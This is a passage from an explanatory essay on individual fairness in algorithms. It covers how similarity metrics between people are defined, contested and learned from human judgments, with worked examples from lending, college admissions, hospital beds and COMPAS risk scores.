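The bank divides the gap in debt payments by 50 and the gap in missed payments by 4, then averages the two results. The distance between Ana and Ben for the loan is ½ × 2/50 + ½ × 0/4 = 0.02. The hospital divides the gaps in oxygen and breathing rate by 20 and averages the results, so the distance for the bed is ½ × 14/20 + ½ × 16/20 = 0.75. Under total variation, their chances may differ by at most 0.02 for the loan and 0.75 for the bed.

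Even a distance of 0.75 between Ana and Ben is too small. If Ana, who is struggling to breathe, is certain to get a bed, Ben must have at least a 0.25 chance of one, although he seems perfectly well. The hospital chose sensible features but a poor scale. If it divides both gaps by 14 and counts any result above 1 as 1, the distance between them becomes 1 and it can send Ben home. Choosing a metric therefore means choosing weights and a scale as well as features.

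The bank might also object that seriously ill people miss more repayments, so Ana's oxygen level is relevant to the loan. But "relevant for the task" is ambiguous. A feature can be relevant because it helps to predict the outcome or because it is a legitimate ground for the decision, and Ana's illness could help to predict repayment without being a legitimate ground for the bank's decision. The same question arises about race in predicting whether defendants will reoffend. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment that puts it to crowdworkers.

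Some tasks are narrow enough to determine most of what counts as similar. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) gives the example of diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, where the metric should compare only the features related to pneumonia. Two X-rays that differ only in a broken rib are then at distance 0, though they would be far apart if the task were diagnosing fractures. The images alone don't determine which task applies, and the paper calls finding a metric from data alone, without further context, an ill-posed mathematical question.

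### Ground truth, agreement or invention

Dwork and colleagues describe the similarity metric d in three ways. Ideally, d expresses the ground truth about how alike two people are for the task. Where nobody has access to that truth, d is the best approximation that society has agreed on, and they expect most real metrics to be of this kind. They also allow for a metric that somebody deliberately adjusts or makes up, as some admissions offices do when they add points to the test scores of disadvantaged applicants. The linear program accepts any d, so the mathematics is the same in all three cases.

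How a person could contest a distance depends on which reading of the metric d is used. Suppose d places a rejected applicant 0.3 away from someone who got in, and she has evidence that students with files like theirs do equally well. If d is supposed to be ground truth, her evidence shows that d is wrong. If d is a social approximation, her evidence is a reason to revise it, but she has to persuade whoever maintains the agreement. If the college constructed d to serve a policy, she would have to argue against the policy, because the college never meant the distance to describe the two applicants.

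The closest thing to a ground-truth metric that Dwork and colleagues mention is AALIM, a project to support heart specialists. It uses heart ultrasound videos, heart sounds, electrocardiograms and physicians' reports to find earlier patients who resemble the current one, and shows what other doctors concluded about them. AALIM did not yet provide the numerical distances that the Lipschitz condition needs.

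Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one, because they did not trust the decision maker to set it. A bank that controlled the metric could place unwanted customers far from everyone else, and the fairness condition would then let the bank treat them as it liked.

"Fairness Through Awareness" cites the political philosopher John Rawls in proposing that the similarity metric be public and open to discussion and continual refinement. Colleges, lenders and advertisers already compare people, often without saying how. For instance, an advertiser may assume that people who buy one product in one postcode resemble people who buy another product somewhere else. Publishing the metric would let outsiders challenge such assumptions. It would also show applicants which features to work on, including some they could improve without becoming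 better suited to the task.

They raise, but don't develop, the idea of letting internet users pick a metric from a menu, with each option protecting certain attributes. They ask whether it makes sense to apply different metrics to different users. This is difficult because the Lipschitz condition compares pairs of people, so if two users choose different metrics, there must be a rule for which one applies to the comparison between them.

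Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, interprets the external, revisable metric as a Rawlsian mechanism and says the definition would seem circular without it. He compares it to an early thought experiment by Rawls, in which the members of a society choose the rules by which they will all be judged. If everyone subject to an algorithm had agreed on its metric, they would have some reason to accept its decisions. They would have less reason if a regulator had chosen the metric for them.

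People can agree on individual fairness without agreeing on how to measure similarity. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) asked participants what fairness meant to them, and their answers overwhelmingly matched individual fairness. Those answers left open what makes two job seekers similar, what makes someone qualified, and who decides. The study also applies the principle to companies, so that similar job postings should get similar shortlists. A hiring system would therefore need one similarity metric for people and another for jobs.

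### Credit scores and merit

Dwork and colleagues include credit scores among the metrics that lenders already use, but they add in a footnote that a one-dimensional score has an obvious interpretation as a measure of quality rather than similarity. A score of 720 is better than a score of 650, but the distance between them is 70 in either direction because d(x, y) must equal d(y, x). Turning the scores into distances therefore discards the information about who ranks higher.

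When people are compared on several attributes, there may be no single ranking of them. Suppose one applicant scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in writing, and another scores 50 and 90. If a college compares applicants by total score, both have 140, so the distance between them is 0 and they must have the same chance of admission. If it compares them subject by subject, they are 40 points apart in each, though neither is better overall. An engineering department and a literature department could then reasonably prefer different applicants.

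*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) ranks people by how qualified they are and uses no separate similarity metric. Its rule is that a decision maker must never favour a less qualified person over a more qualified one. In the lending example, a lender sees one applicant from each of several populations in every round, picks one and observes only that person's repayment. An applicant's quality is the lender's expected reward from choosing them. With high probability, in every round, one applicant may have a better chance of being picked than another only if the first has higher quality, so applicants of equal quality must have equal chances.

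Neither this rule nor the Lipschitz condition implies the other. Suppose three borrowers have repayment probabilities of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.50, and d is the difference between two borrowers' probabilities. Giving all three the same chance of a loan satisfies both conditions. Lending only to the first satisfies the merit rule but violates the Lipschitz condition, because the first two borrowers are only 0.01 apart. Giving them chances of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.40 satisfies the Lipschitz condition but violates the merit rule, because the second borrower has a better chance than the first despite being less likely to repay.

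The merit rule also fits the lender's interests, because a lender who knew everyone's quality could follow it by choosing the best applicant. The Lipschitz condition, by contrast, changes decisions only when it conflicts with what the decision maker wants. Joseph and colleagues found that the merit rule still gives the lender worse results while it is learning applicants' quality. Their algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each applicant's quality and gives two applicants equal chances if their ranges overlap. Suppose the ranges are 0.50 to 0.70, 0.65 to 0.80 and 0.75 to 0.90. The lowest and highest don't overlap, but both overlap with the middle one, so all three applicants get the same chance.

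In the simplest version, where each of k groups has a fixed average quality, a fair algorithm needs on the order of k³ rounds to guarantee meaningful progress towards the best policy, and Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can do substantially better. Without the fairness rule, about k rounds are enough. For ten groups, ignoring constants, that is roughly 1,000 rounds with the rule and 10 without it.

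*Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), by Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, drops the division into groups and calls the rule "weakly meritocratic". The rule is weak because it never requires anyone to favour the better candidate. The paper assumes that there is an accurate mapping from people's features to their true quality, and the rule isn't guaranteed to correct for past inequities or biased data.

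Binns describes the merit rule as giving up on a similarity metric, and notes that it needs strong assumptions because nobody knows a new applicant's true outcome. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) write in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that defining a metric seems to require solving a hard fairness problem first, while the merit rule requires strong assumptions about how features relate to outcomes. The merit rule requires judging how good each person is instead of how alike two people are, which is no easier if people disagree about what the decision is for.

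### "Will graduate" and "will benefit most"

A college might define its task as admitting students who will graduate, or as admitting those who will benefit most. Suppose it knew three applicants' chances of getting a degree with and without a place at the college.

| Applicant | Chance of a degree if admitted | Chance if rejected | Benefit of admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
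| Dina | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Eve | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

If the task is to admit people who will graduate, Carl and Dina are almost identical, at a distance of 0.01, while Dina and Eve are 0.24 apart. If the task is to admit those who benefit most, Dina and Eve are at distance 0 and Carl is 0.58 from both. Under the merit rule, Carl ranks first for graduation but last for benefit. Even if all the probabilities in the table were accurate, the college would still have to choose between the two tasks.

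Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, point out that even defining "success at college" requires a subjective judgement. It could mean high grades, finishing a degree, or achievement outside the classroom such as community service, depending partly on the college's goals. Grades are easy to record but may reflect graders' bias or unequal access to study materials. A college that predicts grades may therefore build that bias and inequality into its metric.

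Hospitals also have to decide which similarities between patients matter when they assign beds. Ana may be the sickest person in the waiting room, but if her condition can no longer be treated, a slightly healthier patient might gain more from a bed. Williams's principle that care should be distributed according to ill health doesn't specify whether to compare patients by how sick they are or by how much they would benefit.

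*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) discusses a case in which these choices did damage. American hospitals and insurers use predictive models to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health problems. The models are based on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and many use the cost of care as a stand-in for need. But people with poor access to care cost less than equally sick people with good access. Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model and found that only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy. A metric built from costs would place two equally sick patients far apart because one of them had trouble seeing a doctor.

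### Grit and the grit survey

In the cost example, there is a gap between the quality the decision is about and the data used in its place. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) builds a theory around that gap. Its *construct space* contains the qualities a decision maker would ideally use and the correct distances between people for the task. Its *observed space* contains the recorded data and the distances between records. For example, grit, the ability to persevere towards a goal, is in the construct space, while an applicant's score on a grit survey is in the observed space. Similarly, an employer who wants to know how well someone understands a job may record their years of experience instead.

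Friedler and colleagues define fairness on the construct space, requiring that people who are *truly* close for the task receive close outcomes. But a college can apply the Lipschitz condition only to its records, so it needs an assumption about how those records relate to the construct space.

One such assumption is "what you see is what you get", under which recorded distances differ from true distances by only a small amount, such as 0.01. Two applicants whose true distance is 0.05 then have a recorded distance of at most 0.06. If the college satisfies the Lipschitz condition for recorded distances, their chances of admission also differ by at most 0.06, which is a slightly looser but still useful guarantee.

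A similarity metric based on records fails if the records are biased against a group. Suppose the college uses its earlier metric, the difference in test scores divided by 20, but the test understates the ability of everyone in S by 10 points. An applicant from T scores 75, and an equally able applicant from S scores 65. Under the gradual rule from the previous section, they have chances of 0.75 and 0.25. This gap equals the recorded distance of 0.5, so an auditor finds no violation, even though the true distance is 0. Comparisons within S remain accurate because everyone in S loses the same 10 points. Friedler and colleagues use the term structural bias when measurement distorts distances between groups more than distances within them. They cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African-American test takers.

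The opposing assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the underlying quality. A gap between their recorded scores must then come from the measurement. Friedler and colleagues allow two interpretations. The groups may really be equal, or they may differ for reasons outside people's control, such as the quality of local schools, that the decision should disregard. The mathematics is the same for both, but the first is a factual claim that evidence could refute and the second is a moral position. Someone who takes the moral position is constructing a metric rather than discovering one, which Dwork and colleagues allow.

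The two assumptions conflict when the records show a gap between the groups, because the college must then treat the gap either as real or as an error. Both can hold if the records are accurate and show two equal groups. Biased measurement could also enlarge a real difference, in which case both assumptions are wrong. The college can't check the construct space directly, because grit and potential are unobservable.

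Similarity also depends on the point in people's lives at which they are compared. A college might care about applicants' diligence and intelligence as they are now, or about the potential they had at birth. To act as a social equaliser, it might also consider what applicants would have been like with equal class backgrounds. Friedler and colleagues connect this to the economist John Roemer's view that people should be held responsible for their efforts and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. Disagreements about fairness are then partly about the age at which society should stop compensating for unequal circumstances and start holding people responsible.

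### Similarity as something to measure

Friedler and colleagues assume that the construct space has correct distances, even if nobody can see them. Jacobs and Wallach doubt this, arguing that the similarity of two people is an "essentially contested" construct, meaning that people understand it in several ways that depend on context and sometimes conflict. They add that similarity involves subjective or personal aspects of human experience. They criticise the phrase "as agreed upon by society" in Dwork and colleagues' paper because it obscures how hard it would be to state and test the assumptions behind such an agreement. They make a similar criticism of Joseph and colleagues' term "true quality", which they also consider contested.

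Jacobs and Wallach recommend measuring such things the way social scientists measure intelligence or social class, by stating which understanding of the construct they are using and then testing the measurement. One test is whether the result stays the same over time when the thing itself hasn't changed. They cite an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A colleague who scored 10 in both years would have been 4 points away from him the first year and 86 the next, although it is very unlikely that either of them had changed that much.

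Another test is whether a measurement captures what it should and nothing else. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system measured monthly income by adding up the wages a person received in a fixed one-month period. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. A colleague with the same salary but different paydays should be at distance 0 from this person for deciding benefits, but their recorded incomes could differ by £1,000.

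Comparing one measure with another helps only if they don't share a flaw. Two metrics of criminal risk that use arrests will probably agree, even if police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct. Jacobs and Wallach would also examine the consequences of using a measurement, since the harm it does can reveal that it was measuring the wrong thing.

Jacobs and Wallach's claim that similarity is contested is more convincing for some tasks than others. Two radiologists who disagree about an X-ray can still agree on what pneumonia is, and further tests could settle the matter, but no amount of data about applicants would settle a disagreement between two admissions officers about what potential is. Dwork and colleagues could reply that this is why they wanted the metric to be public and open to revision. But Jacobs and Wallach object that mathematics can hide a dispute about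 values from the people it affects, and publishing a table of distances wouldn't prevent that. Ana and Ben could do little with the number 0.02 unless the bank also explained that it had counted their debts and missed payments but ignored Ana's illness, and why.

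## How a similarity metric is obtained

Dwork and colleagues did not provide a similarity metric, and they considered obtaining one to be one of the hardest parts of their framework. They suggested several approaches, and later researchers have mostly developed the one that involves asking people.

### The first proposals

The easiest option is to reuse comparisons that institutions already make, such as credit scores or the mixture of grades and test scores that some colleges use. Dwork and colleagues thought that standard machine learning could help measure similarity between two people from the same group. Comparing people across groups may take human insight. A test can correctly rank the applicants within group S and within group T without showing which score in S corresponds to which score in T.

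They also saw a use outside the clinic for AALIM, the decision-support system for heart specialists. In 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that life insurers were experimenting with online tracking data, such as food purchases and exercise habits, to estimate applicants' risk of disease. If AALIM could provide a metric for how similar two people's medical conditions are, a regulator could require insurers to offer similar policies to similar patients.

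Fleisher objects that a system built for diagnosis is unlikely to contain the moral judgments that a fairness metric needs. Suppose two patients have the same narrowed artery, one from smoking and the other from an inherited condition. A cardiologist choosing a treatment may be right to regard them as alike. An insurer setting a price also has to decide whether it may charge the smoker more, which it can't determine from ultrasound videos.

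Dwork and colleagues also suggested building a metric for T alone and then matching each member of S with a counterpart in T. In the earlier example, the most talented pupils in S study engineering and the most talented in T study economics. An expert who knows both customs would match a gifted engineer from S with a gifted economist from T. The engineer is then at distance 0 from that economist and has the same distances to everyone else as the economist does. Computer scientists call this kind of problem metric labelling. With 200 applicants in S and 800 in T, the expert makes 200 matches instead of judging 160,000 distances between the groups.

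The last proposal was to question a panel of experts. Suppose there is a right metric d\*, and the panel can report d\*(x, y) for any pair. Dwork and colleagues asked how few questions would yield a metric d that is never wrong by more than a factor of C. If C is 2, a pair whose true distance is 0.1 must get a value between 0.05 and 0.2. Asking about every pair among 1,000 applicants would take 499,500 questions. They noted that known methods for summarising distances might need far fewer if a fraction of the distances could be wrong by any amount. The people in those pairs could then be treated unfairly.

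### Asking which of two people is closer

Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) turned the expert panel into a working procedure. It relies on a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and has no explicit biases. The arbiter has to recognise when people are similar but doesn't have to explain why. Most people aren't used to giving consistent numerical distances, so Ilvento asks for few of them and relies mainly on triplet questions, in which the arbiter judges whether one person is closer to a second or to a third.

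The procedure also exploits an asymmetry in the Lipschitz condition. If a metric overestimates the distance between two people, a classifier may treat them more differently than it should. If it underestimates the distance, the classifier must treat them more alike than necessary, which costs the decision maker something but doesn't violate the condition. Ilvento therefore looks for a *submetric*, a function that never exceeds the true distance by more than a small tolerance α:

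1. The designer picks one applicant, r, as a reference point.
2. The arbiter answers questions of the form "is r closer to x or to y?" until all the applicants are in order of their distance from r.
3. The arbiter gives numerical distances from r to the first and last people in the order. If these differ by more than α, the designer splits the list in half and repeats the step for each half.
4. Everyone in a finished stretch gets the distance of its first member. The estimated distance between x and y is the difference between their distances from r.

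If x is 0.5 from r and y is 0.2 from r, then by the triangle inequality x and y are at least 0.3 apart, so an estimate of 0.3 can't be too high. Rounding within a stretch adds an error of at most α.

Sorting 1,000 applicants takes about 9,000 triplet questions. For N people, Ilvento estimates that the number of numerical questions is on the order of 1/α or log N, whichever is larger. It can be higher if the distances in the list rise in several sudden jumps, but with 1,000 applicants and α at 0.05, the halving never needs more than about 250 questions. Asking directly for everyone's distance from r would take 999.

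Comparing people only with a single reference person r can miss large differences. If x and y are both 0.3 from r, the estimated distance between them is 0, although they could be as much as 0.6 apart. Ilvento therefore uses several reference people and keeps the largest estimate for each pair. If one of the reference people is within γ of either x or y, the estimate is below the true distance by at most 2γ. Reference people chosen at random work well when most of the population has many close neighbours.

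Even a safe submetric can get comparisons wrong. The arbiter may judge that a is more similar to b than to c, while the submetric puts a closer to c. Ilvento points out that this matters when fairness also involves treating different people differently. A tax system that taxed the richest and the poorest at one rate and the middle class at another would seem unfair, even if no difference in rates exceeded the permitted distance.

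For applicants who arrive later, Ilvento trains classifiers on questions such as "is this person within 0.3 of r?" and combines their outputs into a distance. This may fail even when the arbiters agree, because the data may not record what they are responding to. Ilvento thinks people should then probably keep making the decisions, since replacing human judgment in sensitive settings is "a privilege and not a right".

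Most of Ilvento's results assume an arbiter who never makes a mistake, though a relaxed version allows small numerical errors and the answer "too close to call". *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, which Olson, Deng and colleagues published in May 2026, uses no numerical questions and allows for random errors by experts. It relies instead on two assumptions, one about the shape of the metric and one about how experts err.

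The first is that the metric is a **Mahalanobis distance**. If x and y are two people's lists of features, then

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)),

where K is a square table of weights. With two features, on which the people differ by a and b, the quantity under the root is K₁₁a² + 2K₁₂ab + K₂₂b². The first and last weights set how much each feature matters, and the middle one lets a gap in one feature add to or offset a gap in the other. K must be positive semi-definite, which means that the quantity under the root is never negative. If K₁₁ and K₂₂ are 1 and K₁₂ is 0, this is ordinary straight-line distance.

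The second assumption is the **Bradley-Terry model**, a standard model of comparisons from 1952. Each competitor has a score, and a competitor with score s₁ beats one with score s₂ with probability e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)). Here the competitors are pairs of people, a pair's score is the squared distance between its two members, and the winner is the pair that the expert judges to be further apart.

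Suppose applicants i and j have the same grades but differ by one unit in test scores, while i and k have the same test scores but differ by one unit in grades. If the true weights are 2 for grades and 0.5 for test scores, the squared distances are 0.5 from i to j and 2 from i to k. An expert asked whether i is more like j or k answers j with probability e²/(e² + e^0.5), or about 0.82, and wrongly answers k the other 18 per cent of the time. If the two distances were equal, the expert would be equally likely to give either answer.

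The learner infers the weights from the expert's answers. If it starts with a weight of 1 on each feature, both squared distances are 1 and it gives the answer "j" a probability of 0.5. When the expert says "j", one gradient descent step, with a step size of 0.1, changes the weights to 1.21 for grades and 0.81 for test scores, which raises the probability of "j" to 0.60. In practice, each step uses all the answers.

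Gradient descent can reach a poor solution from a bad starting point, because the error it reduces has more than one local minimum. The method therefore first makes a rough estimate of all the distances and calculates a starting table from it. Olson and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the remaining error in K is at most a constant times e^(−T) + 1/n, after T steps with n people. The first term soon becomes negligible, and doubling the number of people halves the second.

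They tested the method on two sets of artificial data, each with 120 people and 20 features, and on real records about employment, credit card default and diabetes. For each dataset, they generated a random metric to serve as the true one, simulated experts' answers from it and ran the method for 200 steps. They then trained a neural network to be fair under the estimated metric and measured its fairness under both the estimated and the true metric. Their measure compares the network's error on people with its error on deliberately chosen near neighbours, so a value close to 1 indicates fairness. All values were between 0.996 and 1.007, and the two metrics gave results within 0.6 per cent of each other.

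The answers in these experiments were simulated, so they show only that the method can recover a metric of this form from people who answer according to the model. The simulation included each possible triplet with probability one half, which for 120 people means about 840,000 answers. At five seconds each, these would take nearly 1,200 hours. A college could at least learn K from a sample of applicants and apply it to everyone, because its weights apply to features rather than to particular people.

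### Asking who is comparable

Another option is to ask a simpler question, whether two people are comparable. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) uses "comparable" for people who differ only in ways that are irrelevant to the task. Both methods in the paper learn a Mahalanobis distance.

The first, FACE, starts with groups of people whom someone has judged comparable. Since the members of a group are alike in what matters, most of the variation among them must be irrelevant. FACE finds the directions in which they vary most and removes them from the metric.

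Suppose a panel picks pairs of equally promising applicants, one with private coaching and one without. In some pairs, the coached applicant is 3 points ahead on the essay and 1 on the test; in others, 6 and 2. FACE therefore gives no weight to differences in the ratio 3 to 1. Any two applicants who differ by 6 points on the essay and 2 on the test are at distance 0, even if nobody knows which of them had coaching. Two who differ only by 2 points on the test are about 1.9 apart. Deleting the essay score wouldn't remove the effect of coaching, because coaching also raises test scores. The drawback is that an applicant who is 6 and 2 points ahead through ability is also at distance 0 from the weaker one.

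FACE's accuracy depends on how well the panel chooses comparable people. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a limit on its error that has two parts. The first shrinks as the number of pairs grows, halving when the number quadruples. The second depends on how much the supposedly comparable people differ in relevant ways, and more data doesn't reduce it. If the irrelevant variation is 5 times the rest of the variation, this second part is 1/(5 − 1) = 0.25. If it is 11 times the rest, the second part is 0.1.

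Their second method, EXPLORE, uses pairs that people have labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that someone calls a pair comparable with probability 2/(1 + e^d), which is 1 at d = 0, 0.54 at d = 1 and 0.09 at d = 3. It then searches for the weights that make the actual labels most probable. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE where people can supply uniform groups, such as first names that a language system should treat alike, and EXPLORE where there is less consensus. In their experiments, training with the learned metrics improved fairness on three tasks prone to gender or racial bias.

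Both methods define d without the square root, which breaks the triangle inequality; taking the root fixes this. For example, if three people are at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a scale, d is 1 between neighbors but 4 between the first and third person, when the inequality allows at most 2.

It can be hard to say even whether two people are similar. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, give the example of hiring computer scientists. Successful researchers in programming languages typically have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning, so a recruiter who compares them directly may misjudge them. It is easier to rank researchers within each field and then treat those at the same level, such as the top tenth of each field, as similar. Where direct comparison is possible, people can say which individuals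 are equally deserving.

Either way the result is a *fairness graph*, a network with a link between each pair who deserve similar treatment. Lahoti and colleagues use it to compute a new, shorter list of numbers z for each person, choosing the lists to minimise

(1 − γ) × Σ W^X‖z_i − z_j‖² + γ × Σ W^F‖z_i − z_j‖².

The first sum keeps people close together if their original records are close, with W^X measuring how close. The second pulls together people who are linked in the fairness graph, where W^F is 1 for a linked pair and 0 otherwise. The setting γ, between 0 and 1, controls the relative weight of the two sums. A constraint prevents the method from giving everyone the same list. Each list z consists of weighted combinations of the original features, so the distance between two lists is a Mahalanobis distance on those features. The same weights apply to new applicants, so the method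 needs no human judgments about them.

Lahoti and colleagues tested this on data about violent crime in 1,993 American neighbourhoods. They collected residents' safety ratings, from one to five stars, for about 1,500 of them and treated neighbourhoods with matching ratings as similar. They then measured consistency, which is 1 minus the average gap between the predictions for pairs treated as similar. Consistency on new cases was 68 per cent with all the ratings and 59 per cent with a tenth of them. Accuracy fell because the ratings often conflicted with the crime labels. The ratings may also be biased, since residents tend to think well of their own neighbourhood.

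One similarity metric for COMPAS, the tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, ranks Black defendants and other defendants separately by the tool's own scores, then links those at the same level in each ranking. Its designers thought it virtually impossible for a person to compare defendants across the two groups without importing historical bias. Linking defendants this way assumes that the groups are equal, whatever their members' actual risk. This is a version of Friedler and colleagues' "we're all equal" assumption, and the metric's validity depends on it.

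People can usually judge the similarity of only a small fraction of pairs. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for networks, such as researchers linked by joint papers. The method alternates between two phases. In the first, a neural network learns to classify the members of the network, with a penalty for representing two people differently when someone has marked them as similar. In the second, another model uses those representations to predict which other pairs are similar and adds them to the list of similar pairs. On its own, this model keeps selecting people who already appear in a marked pair, so the method also adds some pairs at random to include other people.

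Salganik and colleagues repeated the cycle 15 times on each of six networks. On a network of academic co-authors, their measure of unequal treatment was 32,624 for a standard neural network with no fairness penalty, 8,021 when they used only the pairs marked at the start, and 2,780 for FairExpand. But the classification score, where 1 is perfect, also fell from 0.92 to 0.78. On Citeseer, a small citation network, unequal treatment fell from 111 to 77 with no loss of accuracy. FairExpand had the best balance of accuracy and fairness on five of the six networks, by a formula that gives accuracy 70 per cent of the weight.

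In these tests, a formula, rather than people, picked the "similar" pairs by comparing recorded features. Adding pairs at random also treats some people alike whom nobody has judged similar. Like Ilvento's underestimates, this mainly reduces accuracy.

### How people judge defendants

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, made an early attempt to learn a metric from real human judgments. They recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury and kept the 20 who passed checks for attention and speed. In a survey that took about 71 minutes, each participant saw the demographic details and criminal histories of the same 200 defendants from Broward County, Florida. For each defendant, participants rated the likelihood of another crime within two years on a five-point scale, decided whether to grant bail and said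 how confident they were.

The participants' decisions were right 62.4 per cent of the time, judged by whether the defendant reoffended. They also differed widely in how often they granted bail to defendants they rated the same. On average they granted bail to 18.9 per cent of the defendants they thought extremely likely to reoffend, but one participant granted it to 76.5 per cent of them and another to none. For defendants rated "likely" to reoffend, individual rates ranged from 0 to 95.6 per cent.

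Wang and colleagues then trained three standard methods for learning Mahalanobis distances on 140 of the defendants and tested them on the other 60, repeating this with ten random splits. The learned metrics were slightly better than straight-line distance at predicting a defendant's rating from those of similar defendants, and clearly better at reproducing comparisons of the form "a is more like b than c". The gains were smaller when Wang and colleagues used the COMPAS tool's own scores in place of human ratings. The error rate on comparisons was between 31 and 40 per cent for straight-line distance and between 29 and 38 per cent for the best learned metric.

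The larger problem is that these metrics can measure people's predictions rather than their views on fairness. The study counted two defendants as similar if they received the same risk rating, on the assumption that people's ratings reflect their idea of fairness. But a participant who thinks that young men reoffend more often will rate them as higher risk, even while believing that a court shouldn't hold their age against them.

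In later studies, people judge fairness more directly. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* tests a proposed metric by showing crowdworkers pairs of defendants whom the metric rates as very similar but who have very different risk scores. Each worker sees only the features that the metric uses. If the metric is good, workers should call the difference in scores unfair. The more often they call it fair, the worse the metric, because it must be leaving out something they consider relevant.

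*Elicited Adaptation* (November 2026) separates the question of who is similar from the question of how large a gap in risk scores between similar people is tolerable. Wang and colleagues' survey combined the two. Ten annotators judged the similarity of 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. Then 30 Black and 30 white respondents each judged whether the gap in risk scores was acceptable in 200 of the pairs rated similar, giving 12,000 answers. Respondents saw only defendants of their own race, so the design can't show whether Black and white respondents would agree about the same pair. It also leaves out pairs of one Black and one white defendant, where a metric's accuracy matters most.

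There is other evidence that annotators' disagreements are related to their demographics. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) examines whether a system should treat two texts alike when they mention different groups of people. It reports that fairness preferences differ between demographic groups of annotators, and that these differences affect the classifiers trained on their answers. It also cites a study by Fleisig and colleagues in which knowing annotators' demographics greatly improved predictions of how each would judge hate speech, so their disagreement was not purely random.

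Disagreement about who is similar is a problem for most methods that learn a metric from people's judgments. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that people agree more than they disagree about what is fair, and Lahoti and colleagues warn that their method loses its advantage without a high degree of consensus. Ilvento's main results assume that all arbiters agree, but Ilvento also discusses what to do if they don't. For small disagreements, a designer can use the smallest distance that any arbiter gives. Large disagreements call for discussion, because they may reflect different expertise, a fault in the data or a real lack of consensus in society. Ilvento would be more worried if arbiters never disagreed. Learning a separate metric for each arbiter also lets the designer add or remove arbiters later without starting again. Ilvento leaves open how to choose arbiters, including whether disadvantaged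 groups should appoint some.

Even one person's judgments of similarity may not fit a metric. In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020) argue that such judgments may violate the triangle inequality and are unlikely to follow a simple formula such as the Mahalanobis distance. In an earlier method by Gillen and colleagues, a judge only has to flag unfair decisions, and the algorithm gradually learns the metric behind the flags, but the method assumes that this metric is a Mahalanobis distance. Bechavod and colleagues also use flags, but they train the classifier on them directly instead of trying to learn the metric.

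### Averaging and shared bias

Consulting more arbiters helps if they disagree at random. Fleisher objects that this works only if there is a fact about how similar two people are and judgments scatter evenly around it. Decades of psychological research suggest that people make systematic errors, including implicit biases about race and gender. Fleisher compares this to economics, where classical theory treated people's departures from rational choice as noise until psychologists showed that many of these departures were in the same direction.

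Suppose the true distance between an applicant from S and an applicant from T is 0.1. Each arbiter's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the right-hand column, every arbiter also overestimates the distance between people from different groups by 0.2.

| Number of arbiters | Average estimate, random error only | Average estimate, with shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 ± 0.20 | 0.30 ± 0.20 |
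| 100 | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 ± 0.002 | 0.30 ± 0.002 |

With 10,000 arbiters, the random error almost disappears, but the bias is as large as with one. The Lipschitz condition lets the two applicants' chances differ by up to 0.3, three times the proper limit, and the metric looks more trustworthy because so many people contributed to it.

Triplet questions have the same problem. Suppose the applicant from T is 0.2 away from another applicant from T. The applicant from S is actually closer but seems to be 0.3 away, so most arbiters wrongly choose the other applicant from T. A method that learns from their answers will give weight to group membership, or to features that reveal it, because that reproduces the answers. Mukherjee and colleagues hope that a metric can at least capture the judgments on which people agree, but those judgments include any bias that everyone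 shares.

Fleisher wrote in 2021 that, as far as he knew, no one working on these methods had explicitly considered implicit bias. But Ilvento had considered it in 2019 and suggested a check. The system asks arbiters whether a sensitive feature, such as race, *should* affect a particular judgment. If they say no, it shows the same case to other arbiters with that feature removed or changed. If the 0.3 in the example falls to 0.1 when arbiters can't see which group the applicants belong to, the designer has found the bias. Ilvento calls the check incomplete because it is probably impossible to remove every sign of race or gender from a file. The check would also miss a bias against something the arbiters consider relevant, such as a school's reputation.

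Lahoti and colleagues' separate rankings protect better against this bias. If arbiters undervalue everyone in S by the same amount, the order within S doesn't change, and linking people at the same level cancels the error. The linking doesn't cancel a bias that affects some members of S more than others, such as a prejudice against those with a strong accent. It also doesn't help if the groups really differ in something that matters for the task.

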